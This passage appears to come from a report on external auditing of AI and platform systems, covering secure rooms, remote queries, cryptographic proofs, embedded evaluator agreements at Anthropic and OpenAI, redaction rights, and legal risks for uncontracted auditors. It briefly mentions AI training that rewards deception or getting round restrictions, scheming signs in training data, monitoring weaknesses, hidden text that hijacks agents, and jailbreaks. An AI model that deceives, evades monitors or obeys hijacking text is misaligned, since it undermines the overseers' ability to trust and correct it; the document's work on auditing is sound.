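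An auditor can learn about outcomes only once a system is in use. Test recordings can't show whether the people a hiring program selected were still in their jobs a year later. Outcome records also let an auditor compare groups of applicants and can reveal problems that only some customers have. For example, the second Epic sepsis model needed different alert thresholds at different hospitals.

Pre-release test results go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests testing again after a major model update, a new tool such as web search, or an advance elsewhere that lets users get more out of the same model. An auditor could watch for the first two in the company's change records. The third can happen without the company changing anything, so an audit that expires only when the company announces a new version would remain in force after such an advance.

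### Testing without revealing secrets

Companies have reason to restrict access, since a leaked model or training method could help a competitor or a criminal. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer who has seen them could train on them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise want remote evaluations to protect both sides.

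Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit in a few sentences. A competitor would need a great many chains of thought to copy a model's abilities, so a company can let an auditor read them on the company's own computers and limit how much data leaves. But an auditor who has understood an algorithm can't forget it, so for that kind of secret companies mostly have to rely on confidentiality agreements, as they already do with financial auditors.

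#### Secure rooms

In a secure room, the auditor examines files or runs tests on the company's isolated computers and leaves with only approved notes. This arrangement suits source code, contracts and samples of training data. It protects well against bulk copying, but an auditor could still remember a short secret.

The auditor still can't be sure that the files in the room are complete or that the model there is the one in use. The auditor can partly check the model by testing whether it produces the same outputs as the public product under the same settings, but this wouldn't reveal missing files. Readers of the report also can't repeat the work.

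#### Remote queries

With remote queries, the auditor sends tests to a model or dataset that stays with the company. The simplest version gives black-box access, but a well-designed connection can give de facto white-box access by running the auditor's code on the model's internals and returning the results.

The same approach works for training data. Apollo suggests that an auditor could send the developer instructions for an AI grader to search the data for signs of scheming, and get back only the scores. The auditor would probably need to see some raw examples to improve the instructions, so the developer could also return the highest-scoring records, or those on which two graders disagreed most.

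If the developer runs the tests, the auditor has to trust that the developer used the right model and all of the data, and returned every result. The developer also sees the test questions. An auditor who can query the checkpoints directly doesn't have to rely on the developer as much and can ask follow-up questions, but still can't be certain which system is answering.

#### Cryptographic proofs

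Cryptography can help establish which model the auditor is testing. The company gives the auditor a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. Later, an inspector with access to the file in use can compute its fingerprint and compare the two without the auditor seeing the weights.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can also prove mathematically that the model with that fingerprint produced a particular output from a particular input. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights. For large models, producing the proof usually takes far more computing power than running the model, so this method is more practical for small models or a few selected results.

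Fingerprints can also reveal whether a company has altered its training records. Suppose the company fingerprints every record and gives the auditor the list. The auditor then picks 300 records at random and inspects them in a secure room. If the company has altered 1 per cent of the records since making the list, the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures. But the sample won't include records that the company left out before making the list.

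Cryptography can't establish that the company disclosed every model it runs or that the test questions were good. For example, a company could prove that its interview program gave 30,000 applicants the scores it reported, but if none of them had a stammer, the proof wouldn't show how the program scores people who stammer.

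## Access granted by agreement with the company

An auditor without legal powers can examine a company's internal systems only if the company agrees. The company gives access to some of those systems, and in return the auditor accepts limits on who does the work, what they examine and what they publish. The auditor gets evidence it couldn't get from the public product. The company learns about faults it may have missed and gets a report that people are more likely to believe than its own.

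Most of these limits are reasonable individually. A company that shows outsiders an unreleased model has good reason to check who they are and to keep trade secrets out of their report. But together the limits can give the company a lot of influence over an audit, even if it never asks anyone to change a finding.

### The 2020 election study

A large social media study relied on this kind of agreement before frontier AI companies began giving evaluators access. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political views during that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 academics, who worked with Meta's researchers. The terms protected the academics fairly well. Meta paid for the data collection but didn't pay them, they registered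 their hypotheses and methods in advance, and they had the final say over what the papers concluded. But only Meta's employees could work with the raw data.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project independently. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but argued that the project should not be a model for later collaborations. Meta had influenced the agenda, and the academics were independent only because Meta allowed it. Outsiders in this position also can't ask for data they don't know the company has.

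A later dispute concerned one of the study's experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' normal feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users saw more material from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the normal feed, and their political attitudes barely changed. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

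Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in a letter to *Science* that the comparison group had not seen the normal feed throughout the experiment. After the election, Meta had made emergency changes to the feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the group saw less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment. Meta replied that it had made these measures public at the time.

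That reply answers a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't make the result a better guide to how the feed works in an ordinary month. The academics controlled the analysis, but Meta still controlled the product they were measuring. An AI developer could cause the same problem by changing a model's filters halfway through an assessment, perhaps for good safety reasons. Evaluators can guard against this by asking for a dated record of every change to the systems they are testing.

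### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a pledge that Gyges quotes. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei wanted every frontier company to do the same. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised employee-like access on 12 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published six days later, also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as signs of support for embedding evaluators.

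On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord also covers protection against AI systems gaining access they weren't meant to have, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

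The Accord requires less than the two company heads had promised. By Anthropic's account, its signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could probably do that by hiring a firm to test a finished model through its public interface, where the firm would see far less than an employee can. When OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, and takes the omission as a sign that the company is backing away from it.

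### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Both companies had let outsiders test models before, on much tighter terms. OpenAI had given testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and had let several organisations read a model's chain of thought. But in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that results from testing before release were confidential or needed its approval. It also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models. Testers who wanted to publish freely had to repeat their tests on the released product.

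Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them but can require METR to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. These other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

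OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR and Apollo Research look for misaligned behaviour and weaknesses in monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, assesses the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyses what happens inside models during training.

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms. The METR column describes its assessment of research at Anthropic, which began a month before Amodei's pledge.

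| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks, from 12 August | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| What evaluators see | Test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power, headcount and AI use, and a private version of Anthropic's risk report | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, and monitoring systems | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
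| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which statements OpenAI declined to confirm | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

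Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce's staff can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

#### Choosing the scope

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document OpenAI published in September on what it wants from outside assessors. The document is built around the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case. They would also check whether training rewarded deception or getting round restrictions.

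These are good questions, and it is hard for a company to invite them, but OpenAI also decides where assessors look for the answers. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and it has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring as well. Transluce sees only the alignment tests that OpenAI selects, so it could do excellent work and still miss the worst problem if that problem is in another test.

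Goodfire's agreement looks more like consulting. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make models safer, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz says this seems a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work could be very useful, but a study meant to help a company debug its training is a weak basis for telling the public whether that training is safe.

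#### Approving and paying the evaluators

OpenAI has to approve every Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Background checks make sense for people who will read unreleased models' reasoning, but a company could cite confidentiality to keep out someone who had criticised it. An evaluator could protect itself by publishing how many of its staff the company rejected and on which of the three grounds.

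Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Forgoing payment removes the fee as a source of pressure, but the auditors still depend on the companies for access, which worries critics of METR's independence.

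#### Talking to employees

Staff can tell evaluators about problems that don't appear in any log or report. METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

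Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If nobody kept the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against reporting an employee's mistake as fact, but it is much less useful when only OpenAI could confirm something it would rather not admit.

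OpenAI has also dismissed researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to be careful. Someone who is unsure whether a conversation is allowed may say nothing, and a list of approved contacts won't help if the only person who noticed a problem isn't on it. It would be better to let any employee raise a safety concern directly with the evaluators, and to protect secrets at the redaction stage. This would increase the risk of leaks, but evaluators who can read raw chains of thought could already leak a great deal.

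METR (2026) sorts non-public information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy makes companies more willing to share information, but it also means few colleagues inside METR can check the work.

#### Delaying publication and settling disputes

OpenAI's September document says companies should get time to fix what assessors find before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow this time, because publishing a way round a safeguard while it still works would help attackers. The argument is weaker for a finding such as "this company's training rewarded deception", which gives an attacker nothing to use. A fixed deadline would help with both kinds of finding, since a company that can delay publication indefinitely has close to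 a veto over it, and a late report may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, which is a useful safeguard because somebody with authority over the company will see what the public can't. But because the committee is part of the foundation's board, the dispute stays within OpenAI's own governance.

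### How redaction rights work

The effect of a redaction right depends mostly on what the company can remove and on whether the auditor can tell readers about it.

Suppose a consulting firm finds that the interview program marks down foreign accents, and the vendor redacts the error rates as a trade secret. The firm can still report the fault, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether an accent lowers a score by 1 point out of 100 or by 30. If the firm can disclose the redaction, readers know that the evidence exists and who is withholding it. If it can't, readers may assume that the firm never measured the size of the effect.

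The 2026 agreements all give evaluators some right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". This is probably the most valuable term in the agreements. It can't restore missing evidence, but it means a company loses some credibility if it redacts heavily.

This doesn't solve one restriction that Transluce has accepted: it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from such a model. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. The restriction therefore covers some of the models for which inside access matters most.

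### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026 is the best test so far of what the public gets from such an agreement. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks.

#### What METR concluded

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

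The main measurement behind this used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Bot Mutiny gives the details:

- Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

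METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

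METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR found a central estimate of just under two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly be above two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

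The public statement wasn't false, but an outsider who had read only that statement could not have known how close it came to being false. METR could show this because it had read both versions and Anthropic let it publish the comparison.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

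#### What Anthropic removed

METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR says the table and the notes in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

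Anthropic's reason is believable. Evidence about what makes AI research faster would help competitors speed up their own, which would add to the risk METR was studying. But the same reason applies to nearly all the best evidence on this question, because the more clearly a document shows how AI is speeding up research, the more a competitor would want it. Even a company acting in good faith would therefore remove the parts of the report that readers most need.

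Companies have redacted much less from other METR reports. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR said that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review of its report on misalignment. How much information the public loses when a company has the right to redact seems to depend heavily on the subject.

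Anthropic has let METR publish harsh criticism too. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since. None of this criticism would have been much use to a competitor, so its publication is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that was both embarrassing and commercially sensitive.

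Readers of the November assessment have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary research paper. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. A second evaluator could read the same redacted evidence, reach its own estimate before seeing METR's, and publish only that estimate and how confident it was. If it also arrived at about two, readers would have much better grounds for believing METR's estimate.

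### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The open letter of 18 September set out what evaluators should insist on before they go inside a company. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, who led *Gender Shades*. Some signatories work for organisations that now have these agreements, among them Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. They had a stake in winning good terms, but they also knew which terms cause trouble. The letter asks for at least five things:

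- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
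- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them. Evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should get access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, including one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

The autumn agreements meet some of these conditions. Both companies work with several organisations, and Transluce can go directly to the board committee. The redaction terms fall short of the letter, which would allow redaction only to protect a critical interest. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the company decides how much of the evidence readers see. Apollo's agreement is better on this point because it rules out redacting a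 finding just for being unfavourable.

OpenAI's agreements are furthest from the letter on access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She compared this to being an employee who has no Slack and can talk only to approved colleagues. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable, but he was glad the assessments were happening because nobody had forced OpenAI to allow them.

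Giving evaluators access to Slack would be a big concession. Staff messages contain gossip, personal matters and plans that have nothing to do with safety, and people may write less freely if they know outsiders are reading. But chat messages are an obvious place for investigators of an incident to find out who noticed what and when. A company could let evaluators search only the channels of the teams they are assessing.

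Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. The industry has no agreed standard, but the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions, was already in use. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

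## Access without the company's agreement

Journalists, academics and campaign groups can test many AI systems without asking the company. They choose their own questions, and nobody can redact their reports. But they work without the company's internal records, and if the company objects it can close their accounts or sue them.

Uncontracted auditors have no agreement with the company about the audit, but many have accepted its terms of service by opening an account. Companies have used those terms to stop audits.

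### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it can show | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | What the product does for one customer | Other customers may get different results |
| Test accounts with assigned traits | Whether changing one trait changes the result | Invented users lack a real person's history |
| Public web pages | Patterns across thousands of pages | Signed-in users may see something else |
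| Data donated by users | What real people received | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Public records requests | How a public body used a system | The records may be incomplete or hard to match |
| Court disclosure | Internal documents, formulas and code | The parties get only what bears on their case |

The artist Reid Southen used an ordinary account to show that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of film scenes. A single copy proves that the system can do this, but doesn't show how often other users get such copies.

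Test accounts are better for finding causes. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) simulated 1,000 web users, told Google that half were men and half were women, and had them all visit the same job sites. Google then showed the men an advert for a coaching service for highly paid jobs 1,852 times, and the women 318 times. Only the stated gender differed, so it must have caused the gap. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google's software, the advertiser's choices or rival advertisers' bids were responsible.

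An auditor can collect a lot of data from public pages at low cost. In 2021 the newsroom The Markup collected Amazon's results for thousands of popular searches. Amazon's own brands and exclusives made up about 6 per cent of the products but appeared first in about 20 per cent of searches.

ProPublica's 2016 audit of criminal risk scores began with a public records request. A Florida sheriff's office released the scores of more than 18,000 people, and the reporters matched them to arrest records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found that about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. The released records did not include the scoring formula, which belonged to a private company.

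A lawsuit can force an organization to disclose the formula behind its system. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and called it a trade secret when families asked why their budgets had fallen. After the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued, the state had to disclose the formula. Experts found that it was based on badly flawed data, and in 2016 a federal court ruled that the budget system violated the families' right to due process. Few auditors can use this route, because it requires a client with a legal claim and often takes years.

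### AlgorithmWatch's audit of Instagram

In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, investigated whether Instagram favoured pictures of people wearing little clothing. It chose 37 professional users in 12 countries, mostly in fields such as food, travel, fitness and fashion, and recruited 26 volunteers to follow some of them. The volunteers installed a browser add-on that opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded which posts appeared at the top of their feeds.

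Between February and May the professionals published 1,737 posts. Image-recognition software classed 362 of them, or 21 per cent, as showing women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men. Such posts made up 30 per cent of what the volunteers saw from these accounts, when the share should have been about 21 per cent if Instagram had ignored how much clothing people wore. AlgorithmWatch estimated that a post showing a woman in a bikini or underwear was 54 per cent more likely to appear, while pictures of food or landscapes were about 60 per cent less likely.

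Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed and said that the feed ranked posts by factors such as interest and timeliness. Both accounts could be true. If users linger on bare skin, software that predicts interest will promote it even if no one at the company decided that it should. The audit measured what reached the volunteers' feeds, but finding out why would have required Instagram's own records. With only 26 volunteers, the exact percentages are also an unreliable estimate of what other users saw.

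### How Facebook stopped two audits

AlgorithmWatch continued the project, and about 1,500 people eventually installed the add-on. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that it was breaking Instagram's ban on automated collection. Facebook also said the add-on breached European privacy law, because it collected posts by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted those people's data as soon as it arrived, but shut the project down in July, saying it couldn't risk a lawsuit against a company of Facebook's size. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

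New York University's Ad Observatory also relied on volunteers, who installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why each person had been chosen. Facebook told the researchers by letter in October 2020 to stop, and disabled their accounts in August 2021. This cut them off from Facebook's archive of political adverts and from CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, both of which they used for other research.

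Facebook's privacy argument had some merit. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app had collected data on millions of people who had never used it but whose friends had. Facebook said the Ad Observatory's extension similarly captured information about people who hadn't consented, and that its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act.

The argument was weaker in this case. The researchers said they collected details about no outsiders except advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. The Commission wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Facebook conceded that the settlement had not forced it to suspend the accounts.

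Facebook pointed out that it offered researchers its own data on how advertisers had targeted political adverts, but it chose what that data included. Researchers collected adverts from volunteers partly to find political adverts that Facebook had failed to label as political, which the company's own data would miss.

### Closed accounts and avoided questions

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe similar problems with generative AI. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Southen, one of the paper's authors, repeatedly lost his account without warning. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

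Companies have more control over researchers who study AI models than over those who study search engines or public social media posts. Most leading models require an account, and only the user and the company see the answers. An auditor who loses their account can't continue the audit and may also have to stop other work that depends on the same model. Partly for this reason, many researchers tested Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run on their own computers.

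The threat of suspension can also change what people study and whom they tell. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they might pick milder subjects, such as text rather than offensive images, or share a finding only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations, so it can't show how common such caution is, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

### US law in 2026

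The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. The question for auditors has been whether breaking a website's terms counts as exceeding authorised access.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers to check hiring websites for discrimination, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking such terms would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling helps anyone who uses test accounts, but other courts don't have to follow it.

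The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of a computer that is closed to them. The Court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to close off that part or whether doing so requires a technical barrier such as a password.

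Pages that anyone can read are therefore fairly safe to collect. A federal appeals court in California said in 2022 that the company hiQ probably didn't break the Act by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Collecting data through an account is riskier. The same court ruled in 2016 that a company broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it, so an auditor who gets a letter like the Ad Observatory's can't safely ignore it.

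#### Terms of service

An auditor who hasn't broken the anti-hacking law can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022 a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake accounts. In 2024 another court held that Meta's terms did not prohibit a company from collecting public data while logged out. An auditor is safer without an account, but most AI products can't be tested that way.

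According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), companies' policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (bypass their safety rules), even to assess threats to national security.

#### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2023 researchers asked for an exemption for work on the trustworthiness of AI. The Librarian of Congress refused in 2024, partly because the Copyright Office thought common research methods didn't need one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three methods that don't violate Section 1201 on their own: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing limits on how fast a user can send requests.

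The same acts may still breach a contract or the anti-hacking law. Breaking encryption for research that isn't about security is probably still illegal under Section 1201, and the next regular chance to win an exemption is in 2027.

#### Protection for security research only

Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover an auditor who tests for discrimination. At a 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for such protections, said the law needs to cover bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs explicitly. Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten recent state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* and found that none included a safe harbour for AI-assisted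 security research.

#### X's lawsuits

X, formerly Twitter, has sued two groups that published critical research about it. In 2023 it accused the Center for Countering Digital Hate of collecting posts in breach of X's terms, and blamed the group's reports on hate speech for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that the lawsuit was about punishing the group for its speech.

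X also sued Media Matters, which had reported that adverts for big companies appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. X said that the group had produced these results by following only extremists and large brands and then refreshing the feed until the adverts appeared. If so, the test could show that such pairings were possible but was weak evidence of how often ordinary users saw them. This is a fair criticism of the method, but X could have made it by publishing its own figures. A lawsuit can harm a small organisation long before a court decides who is right. Media Matters laid off staff in May 2024, and its president said that it faced a legal assault on several fronts. A Texas judge allowed X's lawsuit to proceed that August.

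### The proposed safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for two.

- A legal safe harbour: the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers, treats their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, and waives any terms that forbid it.
- A technical safe harbour: the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It offers a transparent appeal and restores accounts that it suspended wrongly.

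In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, avoid other people's private data and not disrupt the service. The promise would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and misinformation as well as security holes.

One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. There is a fairly convincing answer for lawsuits, because the promise protects only people who kept to the rules, and a court can examine what they did. Protecting accounts is harder, since an automated filter may suspend someone before anybody has considered their motives. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would reduce the company's power to choose its critics, but an artist like Southen, who has no institution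 behind him, might find it harder to get approval than to open an account.

The promise also gives little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed in 2024. And it can't protect anyone from prosecution, since generating some kinds of images is a crime even if the purpose is to test a filter.

### Which companies have adopted it

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI reported that none of the seven developers in the study gave comprehensive protection.

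In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, and to support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide on its own whether someone acted in good faith, which addresses one of the main faults of the earlier policies. But companies must opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research applies by default to new programmes. Adopting the AI version also doesn't let researchers test any more systems than before.

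Anthropic's policy, as Johnson describes it, protects people who test its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability and do no more than they need to prove it. They can't tell anyone else about the vulnerability without notice from Anthropic, which says it only wants to coordinate the timing of disclosure.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cases such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. General jailbreaks are out of scope. If an auditor found that ChatGPT ranked job applicants lower for having foreign-sounding names, OpenAI would decide case by case whether to accept the report, because that flaw isn't on its list. OpenAI looks for flaws with a clear, discrete fix. It also runs a bounty on biological risks, but accepted applicants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so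 they give up much of the freedom to publish that an auditor without a contract has.

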